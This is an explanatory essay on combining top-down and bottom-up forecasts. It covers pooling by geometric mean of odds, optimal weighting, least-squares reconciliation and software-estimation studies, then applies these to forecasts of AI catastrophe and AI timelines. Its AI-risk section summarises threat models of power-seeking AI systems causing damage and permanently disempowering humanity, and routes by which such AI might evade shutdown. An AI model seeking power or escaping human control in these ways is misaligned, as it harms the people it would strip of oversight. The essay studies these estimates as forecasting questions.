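Samotsvety pools probabilities with the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). To pool n forecasts, a forecaster multiplies their odds, takes the nth root, and converts the result x back to a probability with x/(1 + x). In the booking example, the two estimates of the chance of launching on time were 60% and one in three. Their odds are 1.5 and 0.5, and the geometric mean is about 0.87, or a probability of 46%. The ordinary average of the two probabilities is 47%.

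The choice matters much more for small probabilities, as Rodríguez's figures show. One very low forecast can also greatly lower the geometric mean, so Samotsvety drops the highest and lowest answers. In March, dropping them raised the pooled risk from 3.1 to 24 in a million, a larger change than any single disagreement with Scoblic.

For quantities such as costs, the usual method is a weighted average. Suppose two estimates are unbiased, their errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. If the first estimate gets weight w and the second gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is:

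w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight that makes this as small as possible:

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

If the two estimates have equally large errors, each gets half the weight, and the variance of the average is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of one estimate, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging halves the variance when ρ = 0 but cuts it by only 10% when ρ = 0.8. If the second estimate's errors are twice as large as the first's, it should get 20% of the weight when ρ = 0 and none when ρ = 0.5. Forecasters rarely know the error sizes or their correlation well, so equal weights seem a reasonable default unless one estimate is clearly worse.

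Averaging can't remove a bias that both estimates share. *Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) describes a study in which 14 project leaders estimated a project that had taken 8 person-months. Their own estimates averaged 28.4, and two commercial estimating tools gave averages of 27.7 and 48.5. The leaders then combined all three by judgement, and their combined estimates averaged 27.7, still more than three times the actual effort.

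Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, an early version of a paper published in 1979, give a more general method. They consider someone estimating the chance of a major US energy crisis within ten years. That person could judge it whole, build a model of supply and demand, or split it according to whether there is an oil embargo:

P(crisis) = P(crisis given embargo) × P(embargo) + P(crisis given no embargo) × P(no embargo)

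The two answers will usually differ. Lindley and colleagues compare someone in this position to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances don't quite fit together, and who adjusts them all to satisfy the laws of geometry. A surveyor can reduce the errors by measuring again, but people remember their previous answers, so repeating a judgement helps less.

One of their methods is least squares, which makes the smallest total adjustment that satisfies the laws of probability and changes less reliable judgements more. In one example, one author estimated another's chances of dying from heart failure, cancer, other diseases and unnatural causes as 33%, 27%, 23% and 12%. These add up to only 95%, so if all four estimates are equally reliable, least squares adds 1.25 percentage points to each.

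The same idea works for a chain if the forecaster uses logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. If the three links and the direct answer in Samotsvety's October forecast were equally uncertain, with independent errors, least squares would raise each link by a factor of 1.36 and lower the direct answer by the same factor, so that the chain and the direct answer both came to about 0.048%. That figure is closer to the original direct answer because the chain contains three sources of error. Adjusting the parts this way is legitimate because the forecaster has already recorded the gap and looked for mistakes.

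### When the estimates are thousands of times apart

The choice of average can dominate the result. Vasco Grilo, in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, estimated the annual risk that nuclear war would cause human extinction between 2025 and 2050. From historical data on war deaths, he derived a prior of 6.36×10⁻¹⁴ for extinction through any war. For the inside view, he multiplied three probabilities:

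- a 1.31% annual chance that someone detonates a nuclear weapon in war
- a 4.22% chance that the world then produces too little food
- a one in a million chance that the shortage causes extinction

This gives 5.53×10⁻¹⁰, about 8,700 times the prior. If anything it should be lower than the prior, which covers every kind of war.

Grilo took the geometric mean, 5.93×10⁻¹². The arithmetic mean is about 47 times higher. A geometric mean makes sense if both figures are noisy measurements of the same risk, each likely to be wrong by some factor in either direction. But if they come from rival models and only one can be right, then by the laws of probability, the combined estimate must be an arithmetic average, with each model weighted by the chance that it is correct.

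Critics of such low figures therefore argue that betting odds should average over models. If there is a 10% chance that the true risk is at least 1 in 100,000, the betting odds can't be below 1 in a million, even if the risk is otherwise zero. Grilo accepts that people should be sceptical when a model gives a tiny probability, since most of the real risk may come from the model being wrong. But he thinks it is a mistake to assume every such figure is far too low, and adds that unknown factors could make his estimate too high or too low.

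The critics seem to be right about decisions. An estimated risk of 10⁻¹⁰ can be too high by at most 10⁻¹⁰, but it can be too low by much more, so the two kinds of error don't cancel. The missing models may also matter more than the choice of average. A 1% chance that the right model is a different one, with an annual risk of one in a million, would add 10⁻⁸ to the estimate, about 1,700 times Grilo's published figure.

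### Evidence that combining helps

There is little direct evidence on combining top-down and bottom-up estimates. Jørgensen recommends it mainly because top-down estimates are less affected by forgotten tasks, while bottom-up estimates help people understand the work. The closest thing to a direct test in his reviews is a 1997 study of 26 projects at one company. Experts estimated 21 of them bottom-up, with an average error of 20%. The estimates for the other five used a formula based on how much the software had to do, usually combined with a bottom-up estimate, and their average error was 10%. Applying the formula mechanically would have given an error of 58%, so the experts' contribution probably mattered. But five projects is a very small sample, and the methods weren't assigned at random.

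Jørgensen also reviewed 16 studies that compared expert judgement with formal models, four of which tested a combination. One was the study of 14 project leaders, by Kusters and colleagues (1990). The others were by Myrtveit and Stensrud (1999), Kitchenham and colleagues (2002), and MacDonell and Shepperd (2003). The table shows average errors as percentages, or total errors in hours for the last study, which used two sets of 26 tasks:

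| Study | Experts alone | Best model alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myrtveit and Stensrud | 243% | 127% | 126% or 136%, depending on the model |
| Kitchenham and colleagues | 25% | 44% | 27% |
| MacDonell and Shepperd, first set | 296 hours | 241 hours | 214 hours |
| MacDonell and Shepperd, second set | 410 hours | 223 hours | 226 hours |

The combined estimates were about as accurate as the best single method, which is useful because people seldom know in advance which method will be best. MacDonell and Shepperd looked for rules to predict this and found none. Still, these studies combined expert estimates with model estimates, which is not quite the same as combining bottom-up with top-down estimates. Kitchenham and colleagues also compared different projects, and the ones left to experts may have been easier.

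Psychologists have tested whether averaging two estimates from the same person reduces error. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, asked 101 students to date 40 historical events, and their first answers were typically about 130 years off. Half the students then simply answered again, and averaging their two answers reduced the error by 0.3%. The others had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and give a new one. For them, averaging reduced the error by 4.1%. Averaging a student's first answer with another student's reduced it by 7.1%.

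Herzog and Hertwig also worked out when a second estimate helps. If the true value is 100 and the first estimate is 110, averaging the two improves on the first whenever the second is between 70 and 110. The second estimate can therefore be almost three times as far off as the first, provided it errs in the other direction. So even a rough top-down estimate may improve a careful bottom-up one.

The benefit of the special instructions is less certain. White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* (2013), reanalysed the data with a different measure of accuracy and found no advantage over simply answering again. Students who answered again without the instructions repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with 1% of the time for those who got the instructions, and White and Antonakis wanted a measure unaffected by this difference. In *The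 crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied that reluctance to change one's mind is a real effect and belongs in the comparison. Both sides agree that averaging two answers from one person helps.

A second person probably helps more than a second method. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, had people estimate correlations and found that adding experts generally improved accuracy much more than adding methods. So where possible, different people should make the top-down and bottom-up estimates. This also makes it easier to keep the estimates independent.

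## The cross-check in forecasts of AI timelines and AI risk

Forecasters have made both top-down and bottom-up estimates of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe and how soon it will outperform people. Nobody can score the catastrophe estimates yet, so forecasters can only compare them with each other.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known bottom-up estimate of AI risk in 2021, while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning that they would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. He gave a probability for each of six premises, assuming each time that the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's project, later asked superforecasters to review his report, and they gave their final answers in May 2023.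 The table shows their medians.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build highly capable AI that makes plans and understands its strategic position | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 90% |
| Building AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that will but still looks attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
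| Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| **Product** | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| **Overall answer** | 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to above 10%.

Splitting the question into premises shows where the superforecasters and Carlsmith disagree. The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. For the last three, their product is about one-fiftieth of his, and the fifth premise alone accounts for a factor of eight.

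The superforecasters' overall answer was also about five times the product of their medians. This isn't necessarily a sign of the multiple-stage fallacy, because a product of medians need not equal the median of the products, even when every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three forecasters consider two stages. One gives 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 10% for both. The median for each stage is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. The forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median of the products is 9%.

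The effect can be large in practice, and it can also be in the opposite direction. Nine outside experts who had reviewed the report earlier gave probabilities for all six premises. Multiplying the median probabilities for each premise gives 9.6%, while multiplying each expert's own probabilities and taking the median of the results gives 3.5%. The superforecasters' fivefold gap is therefore weak evidence of bias.

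The 1% also wasn't necessarily a holistic estimate. The survey asked for a rough overall probability of catastrophe from scenarios in which all six premises hold, and forecasters could answer by multiplying their probabilities for the premises. They worked alone first, then challenged one another on a shared platform. The 1% is the median of their final answers. The survey also asked whether each person's product differed significantly from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. That is the right comparison because both estimates come from the same person.

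The nine earlier reviewers show how rarely people make both estimates. For eight of them, the overall probability was the product of their probabilities for the premises, apart from rounding. The exception was Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave 65% overall although his probabilities for the premises multiply to 44%. He had mentioned the multiple-stage fallacy as one of his concerns.

### Objections to the form of the estimate

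Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who put the risk above 77%, objected to how Carlsmith split the question. He argued that survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right, so the stages should describe survival. Eli Lifland made a similar point by comparison with board games, where players often aim for a position from which they are likely to win. He thought forecasters should ask how humanity could reach a state where nobody will deploy an AI that takes over. Carlsmith's premises instead encourage readers to consider one system or group of systems. If 20 developers each independently had a 5% chance of deploying an AI that takes over, the chance that at least one would do so would be 64%.

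Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters and that he could have emphasised it more. But he thought forecasting good outcomes in general would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing obedient AI and risks unrelated to AI. Both ways of splitting the question are valid, and a consistent forecaster would get the same answer from each. It would be useful to try both, because someone who gets 5% from one and 60% from the other has been inconsistent. The probabilities of Lifland's own premises multiplied to 30%, and he put the risk from AI by any route at 35–40%.

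Carlsmith lowered his estimate only a little in response to the superforecasters. He had read their written arguments and found few of them persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. His estimate already took into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He also considered the last premise largely a matter of ethics, where forecasting skill is less relevant. These are reasonable grounds for caution, though anyone could use the first to ignore a top-down estimate that comes without a convincing explanation.

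### Samotsvety's estimates

In September 2022, eleven forecasters from Samotsvety put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. They also gave a 38% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070. They defined AGI as AI that transforms the world about as much as cheap substitutes for all human labour would.

One figure can serve as a rough check on the other. The team gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years and 73% by 2100, so its probability for 2070 should lie between those two. Multiplying them by 38% gives a risk of 12–28%, and interpolating linearly between the two dates gives about 20%. The direct answer of 25% falls within that range, but the range is so wide that many other answers would too.

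The two questions also differ. The 38% covers any catastrophe that AI causes, with no deadline, while the 25% covers only takeovers by 2100 and assumes that no other catastrophe comes first. This makes the product too high to compare with the 25%, but the product also leaves out AGI that arrives between 2070 and 2100, which makes it too low. Samotsvety published no reasons for its forecasts because its members were short of time, so outsiders can't tell which difference matters more. The forecasts also weren't independent of Carlsmith's, since most of the team had at least skimmed his report and they had discussed it over several meetings.

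The individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5% for takeover and from 4% to 98% for catastrophe given AGI. Before they joined, five of the forecasters had not been highly engaged in effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI. Their pooled answers were lower, at 14% for takeover and 23% for catastrophe given AGI.

### Arguing about the gap

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, tested whether discussion could close the gap between sceptics and people worried about AI. In spring 2023 they brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned expert spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

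The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main explanation for their disagreement. They agreed about much of the future. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. For a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping events was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

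The groups disagreed partly about which kind of estimate to trust. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were of little use in forecasting. The groups also used different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. Neither comparison is close enough to settle the dispute. Participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

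The argument about stages resumed after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and listed five ways to avoid disaster:

- a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligent agents
- a 70% chance that ordinary training makes them safe
- a 70% chance that better methods work if it doesn't
- a 60% chance that a near miss leads people to shut the AI down
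- a 20% chance that the AI can't defeat humanity anyway

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

The blogger denied committing the multiple-stage fallacy, because each probability assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that stating this assumption doesn't guarantee that someone has adjusted the probabilities enough. He also objected to the blogger's appeal to the outside view at each step. Someone who gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving each year with superintelligence, because 99% feels reasonable, would get a 63% chance of extinction within a century. He added that the list omits some routes to disaster, such as a single rogue AI among many safe ones. The blogger had estimated the risk from misuse separately, at 8%.

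Harms seems right that the result depends heavily on conditioning. If ordinary training fails to make AI safe, the problem is probably harder than the blogger expected, and better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising the chance of failure to 60% for both the third and fourth safeguards increases the total from 2.6% to 7.8%. The blogger is still right that people can also make the opposite mistake by forgetting to multiply at all.

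### Forecasts of AI timelines

Two older forecasts of AI timelines show how much the methods can differ. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used the human brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, then estimated when somebody could afford it. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces this approach to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg. In 2021 Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson left out such details and estimated the chance of success from the decades of AI research without it, using a more elaborate version of Laplace's rule.

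Cotra's median was 2052 and Davidson's was after 2100. In a 2023 review, staff at the research group Epoch rated how convincing they found each forecast. Cotra's was rated highest among the detailed models, Davidson's among the outside-view models, and Samotsvety's, which had a median of 2043, among the forecasts based on judgement. The judgement-based forecasts mostly agreed with the detailed models, and many gave even earlier dates.

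The AI Futures Project, a group that includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, now updates its forecasts every few months. In their scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. That was their most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later. A supporting model predicted a superhuman coder by December 2028, but Lifland's median was 2030 because he allowed for unknown mistakes in the model. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the timeline forecasts had mainly served to explain the team's reasoning, partly because changing the dates in the scenario would have taken a lot of work. The rough agreement between the model and the scenario is therefore not surprising.

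The group replaced its model in December 2025. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), improvements since *AI 2027* had shifted the results by roughly three to five years. METR, which tests the abilities of AI systems, built a model with eight parameters and criticised the group's new one, which had 33, as too sensitive. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing just one of the 33 could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

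### Three methods that agreed

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (August 2026) forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They tried three measures for setting the level of AI needed: the length of coding tasks AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue.

A simplified version of the second method starts from Kokotajlo's estimates that AI was making programmers twice as fast and that the speed-up minus one was doubling every five months. Full automation would need a speed-up of about 20, so the speed-up minus one would have to grow from 1 to 19. That is log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, they would take about 21 months, which puts full automation in May 2028.

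All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. But their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be. All three methods feed into the same larger model, so they share its assumptions about how fast AI will progress, and the same forecasters chose the inputs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simplified version before choosing some of his numbers.

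Each author then adjusted the model's output:

| Author | Adjustment | Median | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | One month earlier, based on how closely events were following *AI 2027* | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | Less confident, cutting the chance by January 2030 from 70% to 60% | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | Later, for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of data | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

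Kokotajlo's adjustment came from a top-down check. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later revised this to about 75%. At that pace, automated coding would arrive in mid-2027.

### The November forecast

These forecasts were out of date in less than three months. On 5 November 2026, METR published an investigation of Anthropic, based on internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a combined index of tests, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Together, these figures imply that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, which gave the earliest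 dates, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded with several new estimates of when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
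| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the automation of research tasks at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up of software research per point on a capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Use Davidson's simple model of AI improving itself | During 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

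Overall, the authors think such an AI will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This allows for both the full model's February date and the simple methods' later dates. The full model's dates also become later when it includes an estimate that the speed-up was only 1.2 in May.

The February figure is the least trustworthy. Discarding runs that don't match the evidence is sound if the model is right, but the remaining runs had a very low probability under the model, so the model may be wrong. An examination of several possible reasons reached no firm conclusion. The other methods are not fully independent, since several rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's estimate.

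That estimate is uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that METR's figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed difficulty of the test questions. METR also removed from the public version its evidence that faster growth in training computation could not explain the acceleration.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he largely endorsed METR's findings at first but later decided that people were updating too quickly. He suspects that Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling that computing power relative to its trend by itself makes progress 1.24 times as fast.

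Tadepalli also doubts claims that AI makes researchers many times faster. A sevenfold speed-up would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI. When OpenAI surveyed its own researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their colleagues rather than go back from the latest models to an older one. He calculates that this implies researchers work about 1.3 times as fast and overall AI progress is about 1.1 times as fast.

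This is a bottom-up check on METR's top-down figure. If the two effects multiply, 1.24 × 1.1 gives about 1.4, which is below METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Tadepalli expects AI's true contribution to be somewhat higher than the survey implies, so the two estimates may not differ much. His other main objection is that faster AI research doesn't show that AI will soon match experts in every field. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI doing so before 2028 at 35–65%.

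The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks people are right to move their dates earlier, but that some are overreacting and that much of the evidence was available months ago.

### How the forecasts have done so far

Most forecasts have underestimated how fast AI capabilities would improve. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. AI researchers surveyed in December 2024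 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem. AI seems to have solved one, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Extending recent trends worked better than holistic judgement, provided the forecaster chose the right trend. Todd's early forecasts often fell halfway between the long-run trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and progress followed the faster one. He predicted that AI would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. The long-run trend was based on more data but was less relevant, which is another example of the reference class problem. Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, even though events have moved at only 70–90% of its pace.

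The evidence on whether to adjust a model by judgement is mixed. In August, Lifland thought his 2030 median for a superhuman coder looked more accurate than the original model's December 2028. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the model's date will have been closer than his. Cotra's date of 2052 and Davidson's date after 2100 also look late now, but nobody can score them until the technology arrives.

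None of this is much evidence about the estimates of catastrophe. Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the people who forecast AI capabilities well by extending trends have done worse on politics and culture. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about whether people could contain an AI that was already doing serious damage, which depends on how governments and companies would respond as well as on what the AI could do.
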